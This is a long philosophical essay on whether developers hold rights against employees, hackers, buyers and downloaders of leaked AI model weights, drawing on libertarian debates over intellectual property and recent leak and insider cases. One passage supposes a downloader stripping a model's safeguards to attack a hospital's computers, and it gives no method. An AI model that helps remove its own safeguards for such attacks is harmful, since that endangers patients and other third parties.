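# Trade secrecy and the moral status of leaked or stolen model weights

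## Model weights, secrets and the people in a leak

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to a request. Some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models instead. A developer, meaning a company that has trained a model and keeps its weights secret, can lose the secret if an employee leaks the weights or a hacker copies them. A rival may then buy them, and strangers may download them.

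Whether these people wrong the developer depends partly on whether anyone can own information. Trade secret law gives a developer some protection even against people who never promised it anything. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The formula for Coca-Cola is the usual example. The lawyer Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that AI companies build and maintain their models in secrecy, which lets them treat many aspects of those models as trade secrets. Some libertarians think the law goes too far. On their contract-only account, a developer can rely on its agreements and on its property in physical things, but it never owns the information itself, so only people who agreed to keep a secret are obliged to keep it.

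### Weights and copies

Suppose a simple model takes two inputs, multiplies one by 0.8 and the other by −0.3, and adds the results. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. The instruction to multiply and add is the model's design, and the numbers 0.8 and −0.3 are its weights. Training found those weights by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers until the answers improved. Large language models have billions of weights or more, arranged in many layers, but the division between design and weights is the same.

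The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that a model's performance depends on its architecture, training data and training procedure as well as its weights. But the data and procedure are no longer needed once the weights exist, so anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model.

A copy works as well as the original because it holds the same numbers. Anyone who knows the toy model's design and its two weights will also get 1.3, and a copied language model will behave like the original, apart from any randomness its operator adds to the choice of words. Using the copy does not degrade it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented data centres, explains that a model in service constantly reads its weights but never changes them.

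Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A competitor who obtains the finished weights can reuse, adapt or sell the model at what Jain and colleagues call negligible marginal cost. That is a little strong, since the competitor avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for chips and electricity to serve a large model to customers.

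Someone who copies weights also leaves the developer with the original file and the same ability to serve its customers, whereas a car thief leaves the owner without a car. The developer is no longer the only company that can run the model, and it may lose its competitive advantage. That can be a very large financial loss, but people often lose money to competitors without anyone violating their rights, so the size of the loss does not show that the developer had a right not to suffer it. Calling the weights "stolen" means that somebody copied them without permission, which leaves open whether they were anyone's property.

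People can use a model without having its weights. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) covered reports that a group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Such users send requests to machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can shut them out. Someone with the weights can run the model without those machines. Copying weights is also different from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without access to that model's weights, as Sokhansanj stresses.

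### Why nobody can recall a public leak

Most of what people know about weights in public circulation comes from models that developers released on purpose, but copying works the same way after a leak. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where people publish and download models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this puts off many casual users. But removing the file doesn't affect copies that people have already stored on their own disks or uploaded elsewhere, and a determined person can usually find one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report from a Brussels think tank, that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A leaker can also spread a file without a hosting site, the way the French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other.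 The NTIA notes that BitTorrent's designers built it so that no one party could control it.

Some leaks are easier to contain than others. The NTIA expects large and heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, so a developer will often be able to identify and contact the company running a leaked copy. A file on the public internet may also go unnoticed for some time. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told the agency that even public posts are obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on platforms and on who shares the link. A developer that acts within hours may therefore keep the number of copies small, though it cannot confirm that none remain.

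The NTIA cites a March 2023 article in *The Verge* about a Meta language model that had leaked online. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. A possible case has since emerged at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) gives the firm's account of a breach in early October 2026, which affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. It is unclear from that wording whether the intruders obtained weights that anyone could run.

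### Rights against the world and rights against a person

If Ann owns a house, everyone must stay out unless she lets them in, even people who have never met her or signed anything. Lawyers call this a right *in rem*, a right against the world. If Ann lends Ben $1,000, she has a right *in personam*, a right against a particular person, because only Ben owes her the money. If Ben spends the $1,000 on a bicycle from Carla and never repays Ann, Carla keeps the money.

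Secret weights could fit either pattern. If a developer owns its weights as Ann owns her house, everyone who holds a copy without permission violates the developer's right, even if they got the copy from someone else. If the developer has only the promises people made to it, those promises bind only the people who made them, and a stranger with the file is in Carla's position. The developer also has rights like Ann's in physical things such as its servers, which protect the weights indirectly by making it wrong to break into the machine that holds them.

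Ownership of information would give the owner extensive control over other people's property. The libertarian patent lawyer Kinsella (2001), in *Against Intellectual Property*, gives the example of a novel. A reader who buys a copy may not print another, even with their own paper and ink, so the author, who holds the copyright, has some control over the reader's paper. A right in model weights that held against everyone would likewise give the developer a say over what strangers store and run on their own computers. Defenders and critics of intellectual property disagree about whether protecting the developer justifies this control.

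Libertarians start from a few premises about ownership. Each person owns their own body (self-ownership). The first person to put an unowned thing to use, such as a piece of land, comes to own it. After that, ownership passes only by consent, such as through a sale or a gift. Kinsella takes it that all libertarians accept self-ownership and property in tangible things like land, houses and cars, but disagree about intangible things. The novelist Ayn Rand defended patents and copyrights on the ground that people have a right to the product of their minds, and the nineteenth-century anarchist Lysander Spooner wanted such rights to last forever. Kinsella lists the economist Murray Rothbard, the philosopher Tom Palmer and himself among the opponents of such rights. So a libertarian need not hold the contract-only account, because accepting the premises does not settle whether information can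 be owned.

### An invented leak

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends several hundred million dollars training a model and keeps the weights on its own servers. An employee who signed a secrecy agreement when she joined copies the file to a private drive and offers it for sale. A hacker with no connection to the developer also breaks into the servers and makes another copy. A rival firm buys the weights from one of them, knowing how the seller got them, and starts selling access to the model. The hacker then uploads the file to a hosting site, which stores many thousands of files and learns where this one came from only when the developer complains. Finally, an ordinary user finds the link, downloads the file and runs the model on a rented machine. What claim of the developer's could each of them have violated?

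The answer is obvious for the employee, because she made a promise and the developer has a right against her that she keep it. A real counterpart is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a US court convicted in 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets from the company, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In August a judge acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but let the trade secret conviction stand. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and the judge did not think it proved intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

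The hacker promised nothing, but he used the developer's servers without consent, and the developer's property right in them binds even people who never signed anything. It is less clear whether he commits a further wrong by keeping the copy on his own disk. The case is also harder if someone else owns the servers. Jain and colleagues describe developers renting chips in data centres that cloud companies own, and Claims Journal reports that in a second breach at Fireworks, on October 24, the intruder got in through an outside cloud provider that hosts the firm's machines. A hacker who breaks into a cloud company's computer trespasses against that company, so the developer whose weights were on it needs a claim of its own, perhaps through its rental agreement.

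The rival is a knowing recipient, someone who made no promise and did not break in but knows that the weights reached them through a broken promise or a break-in. If the developer owns the weights, the rival violates that ownership by running the model. If the developer does not own them, it has to show that a buyer can share in the seller's wrong, for example by paying the employee to break her word.

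The hosting site keeps a file on its own machines at a user's request, and its contracts are with its users. The developer's letter changes only what the site knows. That knowledge may be enough to give the site a duty to the developer, even though the site made no promise and committed no trespass, but this claim needs an argument.

The downloader is furthest from the original act and may not know that the file was leaked. He and the hosting site are both downstream users, people or firms that copy, run, adapt or host the weights after a leak they took no part in. The developer would have a claim against him if it owned the weights themselves, and it is hard to see what else would give it one. Even that claim is complicated, because downstream users often change what they download. They may train the model further on new data, store its numbers at lower precision, delete some of them or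 merge several models into one. Anyone who thinks the developer owns the weights has to explain how much they can change before it no longer does.

### Wronging the developer, acting wrongly and breaking the law

To wrong someone is to violate a claim that person holds. When the employee breaks her promise, the developer can complain on its own behalf, ask for compensation or let the matter drop. Other people may disapprove of her, but they cannot release her from the promise.

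People can also act wrongly without wronging anyone in this sense. Someone who owns a great painting and burns it out of spite behaves badly, even if nobody else had a claim to it. A person can also wrong one party without wronging another. Suppose the downloader strips out the model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues warn of this sort of misuse, since people who hold stolen weights face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push developers towards caution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Such misuse gives the hospital and its patients a serious complaint against the downloader, but it does not give the developer one.

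An employee may be right, all things considered, to break her secrecy agreement if she sees no other way to warn the public of a grave danger. She may still owe the developer something for the broken promise.

Whether an act breaks the law is a separate question. Downloading a leaked file might be an offence in one country and lawful in the next, and a legislature can change the law. Ding's conviction establishes that he broke US law, but leaves open whether Google had a complaint against him, and why. A supporter of the contract-only account could say that any promise of secrecy Ding made to Google was enough to give it a complaint, and still think that Congress should never have passed the statute.

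A company may also have a claim that it can't enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it. If any of those users had accepted the licence, Meta had a claim against them, but it may have had no practical way to enforce it.

Libertarians think rights determine when force is permissible, so whether the developer has a claim matters a great deal to them. Kinsella argues that to ask whether a law is legitimate is to ask whether it is proper to use force against certain people. A libertarian who says the downloader does not wrong the developer may still think poorly of the downloader, but holds that the developer may not call on a court or the police to remove the file from the downloader's machine.

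## The argument that a secret binds only those who agreed to keep it

In 2001 Kinsella published an argument that would clear the downloader in the invented leak of wronging the developer. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can have property rights only in things over which they can come into conflict.
2. Information is not such a thing, because any number of people can use it at once.
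3. A contract binds only the people who made it.
4. So a stranger who learns a secret, without trespassing or breaking a contract of their own, may use it.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption, which Kinsella defends separately, that people may do whatever they like with their own property unless they invade someone else's or break an agreement. For example, the owner of 100 acres may dance naked on them without needing a special right to do so. Without this assumption, a stranger might still need somebody's permission to use a secret that nobody owned.

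### Conflict and information

Two farmers can't grow different crops in the same field, so they need a rule about whose field it is. Kinsella thinks property rights exist to prevent such conflicts. He argues that if people could conjure up a new lawnmower instantly, it would make no sense to call taking someone's lawnmower theft. In 2001 he used the word "scarce" for things people can fight over. Kinsella (2025), in *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, prefers "conflictable", which is clearer because "scarce" can also mean rare. Kinsella (2026), in a handbook chapter also titled *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, repeats this premise in nearly the same words.

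The second premise is that information is not conflictable. Two cooks who each have their own flour and eggs can bake the same cake from the same recipe at once. In the 2025 and 2026 versions, Kinsella explains this using the economist Ludwig von Mises's distinction between means and knowledge. The flour and the oven are means, and one cook's use of them interferes with another's. The recipe is knowledge, which guides the cook in using the means. Kinsella concludes that people need property rights in means but that owning knowledge is unnecessary and impossible.

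The libertarian writer David Gordon cautions that a good can be in short supply even if many people can use it at once. In a book review quoted in *David Gordon on IP* (2025), on Kinsella's website C4SIF, he points out that many people can benefit from national defence at once, but nobody infers that there is as much defence as people want. Similarly, one model's weights may be easy to copy, but someone still has to pay to train the next model.

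Palmer (1990), in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?*, answers Gordon's point by separating two purposes that property rules might serve. If their purpose is to maximize production, the cost of coming up with ideas matters. If it is to stop people fighting over things that already exist, that cost is irrelevant, because two people can sing the same song without conflict. Palmer and Kinsella both rest their case on preventing conflict. Gordon's point therefore counts against the view that leaks do no economic harm, but it does not refute the second premise.

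### Why a contract stops at the people who made it

If a novelist sells copies of a book to buyers who each agree not to reproduce it, Kinsella accepts that a buyer who breaks this agreement owes the novelist damages. But a friend who hears the plot from a buyer has agreed to nothing. Kinsella likewise asks why a driver who hears of a way to adjust a carburettor so that it works twice as well should have to pretend not to know it.

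Kinsella considers several ways the inventor might still have a claim against the driver. People sometimes make contracts without saying so, as when someone orders a meal in a restaurant, but a person who merely hears about a carburettor has done nothing that could count as agreeing. The driver hasn't stolen the information or got it by fraud, since there are many honest ways to pick up a useful fact, and he hasn't touched the inventor's car. The inventor may earn less once the technique spreads, but on Kinsella's view people have a right to the physical integrity of their property, but not to its market value.

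An inventor or author could try to bind more people through more contracts. Kinsella imagines a novelist who licenses a story to a film studio on condition that the studio requires every cinema to have its customers agree not to reproduce the plot. In the 2025 paper he doubts that such schemes would work in practice. If Amazon charged buyers a dollar for copying a book, many would pay and copy it, but if it charged millions, few people would take on that risk for a $20 book.

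This practical objection is weaker for weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret does not sell them to the public, and it can get a fairly small number of employees and business partners to accept heavy penalties as part of a job or a large deal. But Kinsella adds that even if every buyer signed, one could upload the book, and strangers could then download, print and sell it without breaking any agreement. Strangers could likewise download, copy and sell a leaked weight file without breaking any agreement.

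Palmer gives a similar example. If a Coca-Cola chemist printed the secret formula on leaflets and dropped them over New York, the company would have a claim against the chemist and any conspirators, but not against the people who picked up the leaflets and started making the drink.

Some defenders of intellectual property accept that contracts have this limit. C4SIF quotes Adam Mossoff, a law professor and follower of Ayn Rand, who writes that contracts can recreate some of the protections of intellectual property but never all of them. Mossoff still defends the remaining protections because he thinks people have intellectual property rights without any contract.

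The third premise needs a qualification. When Ann sells her house to Dan, everyone who used to need Ann's permission to enter now needs Dan's, including people who have never heard of the sale. The contract changes what strangers must do because Ann already had a right against everyone else, which she passed to Dan. Two people can transfer or divide such a right, but they can't create one by agreeing between themselves that everyone else must obey.

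Kinsella accepts some divisions of this kind. In the 2025 paper he says a restrictive covenant, such as a homeowner's agreement not to build above a certain height, is legitimate if the owner consented to it. Such covenants commonly bind later buyers of the house too. So a contract about a secret could affect strangers if one of the parties already owned something that the strangers later used. Rothbard thought an inventor does own such a thing.

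### Rothbard's mousetrap

Rothbard set out his view in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that Mises Daily republished as *Knowledge, True and False*. Much of the chapter resembles Kinsella's argument. Rothbard denies that there is a right to privacy. He writes that nobody can own the knowledge in someone else's head, and argues that because people own their own bodies, they may pass on whatever they know, including embarrassing facts about their neighbours.

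But Rothbard makes an exception for knowledge acquired on a condition. In his example, Brown lets Green into his home and shows him a secret invention, provided Green keeps it private. Rothbard says Green gets only "conditional ownership" of the knowledge, while Brown keeps the power to spread it. If Green tells other people, he breaks his word and is, to that extent, a thief.

Rothbard then considers an invention that is no longer secret. Brown sells a better mousetrap and stamps each one "copyright Mr. Brown". Rothbard argues that by stamping them, Brown sells every right over the mousetrap except the right to sell it or an identical copy. Palmer thinks Rothbard misspoke and meant that Brown keeps only the right to reproduce the mousetrap, because otherwise nobody could ever resell a stamped product. On either reading, Green commits theft if he buys a mousetrap and starts manufacturing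 replicas.

Suppose that Black, who has never dealt with Brown, happens to see Green's mousetrap and sells replicas of it. Rothbard says that Black is a violator too, because nobody can get a better title to something than the previous holder had. Courts commonly apply this rule to stolen goods. Someone who buys a stolen watch in good faith does not become its owner, because the thief did not own it. Green never had the right to sell replicas, so Rothbard concludes that Black can't have got that right through Green.

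On the reserved-rights theory, a seller can keep back the right to copy, so later holders never receive it. The theory treats ownership as a bundle of separate rights. Kinsella illustrates this with a landowner who sells the minerals under a field to an oil company, gives a neighbour a right of way across it and lets his mother use the surface for the rest of her life. A later buyer of the field gets only the remaining rights. Rothbard thinks a seller can keep back the right to copy in the same way.

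The theory improves on Rothbard's earlier position. Palmer notes that in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) Rothbard relied on an implicit contract, in which the buyer of a machine marked "copyright" agrees not to reproduce it. That contract gave the inventor no claim against a copier who never bought the machine. Gordon still defends the contractual version, adding that each buyer would have to put the same restriction into any later sale. Kinsella replies that if one buyer leaves the restriction out, the inventor has a complaint against that buyer but not against the person who bought from him.

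Rothbard and Kinsella both begin with an agreement between Brown and Green. They also share the title-transfer theory, under which a contract is enforceable because it transfers ownership of something, not because somebody made a promise. Kinsella says the theory makes no difference to the dispute about strangers to the agreement. In his view, the agreement gives Brown a claim against Green but none against Black. Rothbard thinks it determines how much Green owns, and so limits everyone who gets the invention through him.

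Rothbard's rule would apply to everyone in the hypothetical leak. The developer let the employee work with the weights on condition that she kept them secret, so she had no right to copy them and could not sell such a right to the rival. The hacker had no right to copy them either, so he could not pass one to the hosting site or the downloader. The downloader's ignorance of where the file came from would not matter.

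Rothbard requires Brown to prove that Black had access to the mousetrap and didn't invent it independently. He admits this is harder to prove for mousetraps than for books. It would be easy to prove for an exact copy of a large model's weights, because nobody arrives at the same billions of numbers by chance.

### Two books on a park bench

Kinsella attacks the reserved-rights theory with a story about two books. An author sells one copy of a novel without restrictions and another while keeping the right to reproduce it. Both buyers leave their books on a park bench, where a stranger finds them. The books look the same, yet on Rothbard's view the stranger may copy only the unrestricted one. Kinsella jokes that an invisible tendril must connect the other book to its author. He argues that property rights are supposed to prevent conflict, and that they can do so only if people can see where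 the boundaries lie.

This objection is weaker than it looks. A stolen watch looks like an honestly bought one, and Kinsella himself says that whoever has a stolen watch may have to return it. A right of way across a field may also leave no mark on the grass. In Rothbard's example, Brown stamped his mousetraps. If invisibility were the only problem, a label or a public register would solve it. A rival who buys weights knowing that an employee leaked them already knows where the boundary is. The park bench example shows at most that we should excuse the innocent finder. Kinsella also says that a printed notice can't bind a finder by contract. That is probably true, but Rothbard's theory was meant to work without a contract between the author and the finder.

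In Palmer's best-known objection, an author offers someone a book but reserves the right to remember it. Could the author sue the reader for recalling the main character's name? Palmer thinks that if sellers can hold back the right to copy, it is unclear why they can't hold back the right to remember.

Rothbard's defenders can answer that only some reservations are absurd. Someone who sells a house can keep a right of way through the garden but can't keep a right to decide what the buyer thinks about inside the house. The memory example shows that Rothbard needs a principle to distinguish the two kinds of reservation, which he doesn't supply, but it doesn't show that no such principle exists. Palmer also cites Hegel, who asked whether a buyer really owns a book if its author keeps the power to make copies. Rothbard's defenders can reply that a farmer doesn't fully own a field with a right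 of way across it either, and we don't usually find that puzzling.

Palmer goes on to a harder case, in which a reader memorises the book and recites it to a listener, who writes it down and publishes it. The listener has never touched the author's book. Any right the author kept was over that physical object, not the listener's paper. The author can therefore stop the listener from publishing only if the author owns the words themselves, wherever anyone writes them down. But the reserved-rights theory was supposed to avoid this claim by relying on ordinary ownership of physical objects.

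Kinsella says much the same about Black, who only looks at the mousetrap and then builds one from his own materials. Under the rule about stolen goods, a buyer can't get more than the seller had. This doesn't help Brown, because Black bought nothing from Green and already owned the wood and wire. Covenants don't help either, because a covenant that stops every later owner of a house from adding another storey doesn't stop a passer-by from building a copy of the house on his own land.

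This objection succeeds, and it is strongest against Rothbard's claim about Black. To connect Black to Green's limited title, Rothbard has to say that Black's ownership of "the ideas in Black's head" can be no greater than Green's. That gives Brown a property right in what Black knows, which Rothbard ruled out earlier in the chapter. He made an exception for people who had accepted a condition, but Black had accepted none.

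Kinsella also accuses Rothbard of begging the question by assuming that people can own knowledge. Gordon thinks the accusation is unfair. He says that even if everybody started out free to copy whatever they liked, a buyer could give up that freedom in exchange for a book, so the contract doesn't presuppose that the author owned anything except the book. That is right about Green, but Black never gave up his freedom to copy. Rothbard's argument applies to Black only if Brown owned the design all along, so Kinsella's accusation is fair about strangers.

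Rothbard's theory is more plausible where a physical object changes hands. If the employee in the invented leak walks out with the developer's drive, the developer still owns it, and anyone who ends up with it should give it back. Skye D'Aureous imagined a more interesting case in a January 1970 essay, which C4SIF quotes. A pocket computer is sold on condition that no one opens it without signing a further contract, and every resale carries the same condition.

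Suppose a developer sold robots containing its model weights and reserved the right to open the case. On Rothbard's theory, someone who bought a robot second-hand and opened it to copy the weights would violate the developer's right over that robot, even if the first owner had never mentioned the restriction. On the contract-only account, that buyer would be free to open it. Kinsella doubts that sellers can reserve rights like this, but since he accepts covenants over houses, he would need to explain why robots are different. Even so, the developer's right would cover only the robot, not a file the buyer had already sent to someone else's computer.

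### Lester's case for owning ideas

A libertarian who wants the developer to have a claim against strangers therefore has to argue that people can own information. Several have done so. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian (2011) lists Rand, Spooner and the philosopher Robert Nozick as defenders of intellectual property, but adds that libertarian opinion was turning against it, partly because of Palmer's essay.

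The philosopher J. C. Lester answers Kinsella in *Against Against Intellectual Property*, where he rejects the second premise but does not dispute the third. In a talk that Kinsella transcribed in *Anarchist Libertarian Jan Lester's Argument for Intellectual Property* (2014), Lester says that we can have no contract with a "mere observer", which he takes as a reason why contracts don't protect inventors enough.

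Lester argues that each idea is a single thing and is therefore scarce. There may be millions of drawings of Pythagoras's theorem, but there is only one theorem. Kinsella says that an inventor still has a technique after other people copy it. Lester replies that the inventor has lost exclusive control of it, which may have been the whole point of inventing it.

In this reply, Lester assumes that the inventor's exclusive control was rightfully hers, but he has to show this before he can count its loss as a wrong, since losing business to competitors does not by itself wrong anyone.

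Lester is more persuasive about Kinsella's complaint that copyright makes an author part-owner of a reader's paper and ink. He points out that all property limits what other people may do with their own things. If a farmer owns a field, the neighbours may not drive their tractors across it, yet nobody says that the farmer part-owns the tractors. So restricting what people do with their computers would not by itself make a right in weights unjust.

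Kinsella also asks, in the 2025 paper, how a copyright holder came to have a say over somebody else's printing press. The holder was not the first to use the press, didn't buy a share in it and hasn't suffered a trespass that its owner must compensate for. Kinsella recognises no other way of acquiring rights over external things. He adds in a note that his objection to intellectual property is that the law gives rights over physical things to the wrong people, not that ideas are "not property". This argument is better than his argument from scarcity alone because it doesn't depend on whether we count a theorem as one thing or many, though it does depend on his list of ways to acquire rights being complete.

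A referee for an Australian law journal objected that an example about a block of marble can't settle who owns an algorithm, because they are different kinds of object. Kinsella published the referee's comments with his paper *Law and Intellectual Property in a Stateless Society*, and answered that he disagreed and that his paper had made his reasons clear. His reason, which he gives elsewhere, is that enforcement is always physical. A court can't seize an algorithm, but it can seize a computer or lock up its owner, so any right in the algorithm is in practice a right over the computer or its owner. That puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to use the court, but it doesn't prove that nobody could meet it.

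Lester tries to answer this objection with a thought experiment. Suppose he builds a machine that makes widgets from only air and daylight and never wears out. While he is away, a neighbour uses it to make widgets and sells them in the market before Lester gets there. The neighbour says Lester has lost nothing, since the machine still works and can make as many widgets as he likes. Lester thinks this is plainly wrong, and that inventors are in much the same position when people copy their ideas.

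But the neighbour uses Lester's own machine without permission, which is trespass on any libertarian view. A test of whether people can own ideas would have the neighbour look at the machine over the fence and build another from his own metal. Lester would lose just as many sales, but it is much less obvious that the neighbour would have wronged him.

Lester doesn't think ownership of ideas should last forever. On his theory, liberty means that people don't impose constraints on each other, and an inventor's exclusive right imposes nothing on people who would never have had the idea without her. Once someone else would probably have come up with it, that right becomes an imposition, and she must share it or let it lapse. He contrasts most patented inventions, which someone else would have made eventually, with Dickens's novels, which nobody else would have written.

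Model weights resemble both a Dickens novel and an invention. They are like the novel because no rival would train a model with exactly the same numbers. But rivals do train different models that can do much the same work, so the weights also resemble an invention that someone else would have made anyway. Lester would let some kind of arbitrator set the time limit on the owner's right. For weights, the arbitrator would first have to decide whether the developer owns the numbers or what the numbers can do. A right to the numbers would last a very long time, and a right to what they can do would perhaps be short.

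Lester also complains that telling inventors to keep their ideas secret is like telling shopkeepers not to take their goods to market. The comparison may suit someone who invents a mousetrap, which buyers can take apart. It does not fit a developer well, because a developer can sell its model's answers to millions of customers while the weights stay on its servers.

### Whether weights are knowledge or a machine

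Kinsella's examples of information are things that people can understand, such as a recipe, the plot of a novel or a way to adjust a carburettor. Weights are different. A person could remember the toy model's two weights, 0.8 and −0.3, but nobody could memorise the billions in a large language model, and reading through them would not tell anyone how the model answers a question. Researchers can work out some of what goes on inside a model, but the downloader can run it without knowing any of this, because the computer does the calculations.

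Weights don't fit comfortably into Kinsella's division between means and knowledge. Knowledge, as he describes it, guides a person who is deciding how to use the means available. The downloader is guided by knowing that the file exists, what the model can do and how to run it. The weights are more like a machine part. Kinsella describes means as things that are causally effective in changing the course of events, and weights running on a computer seem to qualify, since changing the numbers changes the output.

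A lathe is one particular object, whereas the same weights can be in a thousand places, so it doesn't follow that weights are means that a developer can own as it owns a lathe. A player piano, for example, plays a tune from holes punched in a paper roll, and its owner can use it without reading the holes or knowing any music. If his neighbour punches the same holes in her own paper, he still has his roll and can play it whenever he likes. Only the paper is conflictable, not the pattern of holes. Similarly, two people can't store different files in the same part of a memory chip at once, but any number of people can store the same weights on their own chips.

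Kinsella's argument therefore still stands, but its conclusion needs rewording because a stranger who downloads weights doesn't learn the secret in any ordinary sense. The argument supports the conclusion that a stranger who comes to have a copy may run it. This follows from the second premise whether or not weights are knowledge, because that premise concerns how many people can use a thing at once, not whether they understand it.

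Having built the model doesn't help the developer's case either. Kinsella discusses a smith who makes a sword from his own metal. The smith owns the sword because he owned the metal, and if he had used somebody else's metal, the sword would not be his. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a model on its own servers owns those servers with the weights in them, but that doesn't make it the owner of the same arrangement of numbers on a stranger's drive.

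The difference between weights and knowledge does weaken some other arguments against intellectual property. Palmer's right to remember is alarming because it would let an author police what goes on in a reader's mind, and Kinsella's driver would have to feign ignorance about carburettors. Deleting a weight file doesn't require anyone to forget anything. Kinsella also asks in his reply to Gordon whether Rothbard's followers are now against "all learning and emulation", but someone who copies weights may learn very little, because they get a working model without finding out how to train one.

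The remaining objection is that a right in weights would give the developer a say over other people's computers. C4SIF quotes two libertarian writers, Daniel Coleman and Manuel Lora, who describe file-sharing as people cooperating to alter the physical state of their own computers, which is as true of sharing weights as of sharing songs.

How much weight this deserves depends on why someone opposed intellectual property. A person mainly concerned with freedom of thought and speech could support a right to have leaked weights deleted with little change to their position. Kinsella could not, because his case was always about who controls physical property such as paper, ink and carburettors, and that includes hard drives.

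## Employees and customers who leak weights

Supporters of the contract-only account agree with most people that the developer has a claim against an employee who breaks her secrecy agreement. But two of them, Rothbard and Kinsella, also hold the title-transfer theory, which makes it surprisingly hard to say what she did wrong.

### A broken promise or an unpaid sum

On the ordinary view, an employee or customer who promises to keep a model's weights secret gives the developer a claim to her silence. Leaking the weights violates that claim, and any money she pays afterwards is a substitute for the secrecy the developer should have had.

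Rothbard rejects this view in another chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, which appears online as Mises Daily's *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*. In his example, Smith gives Jones $1,000 today in exchange for $1,100 in a year. Rothbard says Jones must pay because he has already agreed to transfer the $1,100, so keeping it would be theft from Smith, and forcing him to pay is a defence against that theft. Courts would usually say Jones must pay because he promised to. A promise to marry transfers no property, so Rothbard thinks a jilted partner can't recover even the cost of preparing for the wedding.

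*A Libertarian Theory of Contract* (Kinsella, 2003) describes a singer whose famous friend promises to come to a concert but stays home. The singer is disappointed, but Kinsella thinks the friend violated no right, because the promise was only words and the friend took nothing. *The Title-Transfer Theory of Contract* (Kinsella, 2024) uses "agreement" more broadly than "contract", since not all agreements are enforceable.

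Under Rothbard's theory, a bare promise to keep weights secret is unenforceable, like the friend's promise. To make it enforceable, the employee has to agree to a term such as "if I disclose the weights, $100,000 of my money becomes the developer's". Rothbard calls this a performance bond. His example is an actor who agrees to appear at a theatre and to transfer a fixed sum to its owners if he doesn't. The wording matters because Rothbard would not enforce "I promise to give you $10,000 in one year", but would enforce an agreement to transfer the money on that date.

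Kinsella argues in the 2003 paper that it is impossible to breach a contract, because the only enforceable obligations are transfers of property. On this view, an employee who leaks the weights and pays the agreed sum the same day has done everything the contract requires. She would violate the developer's rights only if she kept the money. If she pays, a firm that recruited her to leak the weights is not an accomplice, because she has not violated the developer's rights.

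A developer that had bargained for secrecy would be unlikely to agree that the payment settled everything. Rothbard can accept part of its complaint, because he allows that people may be morally obliged to keep promises that no court should enforce. A libertarian can therefore say that the employee wronged the developer by leaking, but that the developer may use force only to collect the money. This position is consistent, but it uses the title-transfer theory only to explain when force is justified, and relies on the ordinary morality of promising to explain why the leak was wrong.

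The developer might reply that courts should enforce the promise because it relied on the engineer's word when it gave her access. Kinsella answers that this argument is circular, because the law protects only reasonable reliance, and whether it is reasonable to rely on a promise depends on whether courts will enforce it. But people trusted each other's promises long before they could sue over them, and a developer may reasonably trust an engineer because most engineers keep their word. The developer still has to explain why breaking that trust justifies taking her property, and a libertarian will say that it doesn't unless she agreed to transfer it.

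### The developer's machines and rooms

An employee who leaks weights may wrong the developer when she copies them, before she discloses anything. Kinsella (2004), in *Reply to Van Dun*, points out that an owner can consent to some uses of a thing and not others. If he lends his brother a car to go to lunch and the brother drives it to Canada for a month, the brother is in the same position as a thief. Likewise, a developer lets its engineers use its servers for their work. An engineer who copies weights to a private drive, knowing that this isn't permitted, is using the servers without consent.

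The developer's claim is about property, so it applies even against a contractor who started work before signing the secrecy agreement. It covers her copying of the weights, but not what she later does with the file on her own computer.

A recent case shows how an insider can wrong a company in this way. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

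Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a camera in the room after finding the device, and that the FBI says the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

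If the allegations are true, the contract-only account can explain why he wronged OpenAI without referring to secrets. OpenAI owned or controlled the room and the television, and according to the complaint he had no authority to be in the room. A cleaner who had signed no agreement and planted the same recorder would have committed the same wrong.

### Whether a court can order silence

A developer that learns an employee plans to leak weights would much rather stop the leak than collect money afterwards. It would ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the employee to disclose the weights. Courts enforce injunctions with fines and sometimes jail.

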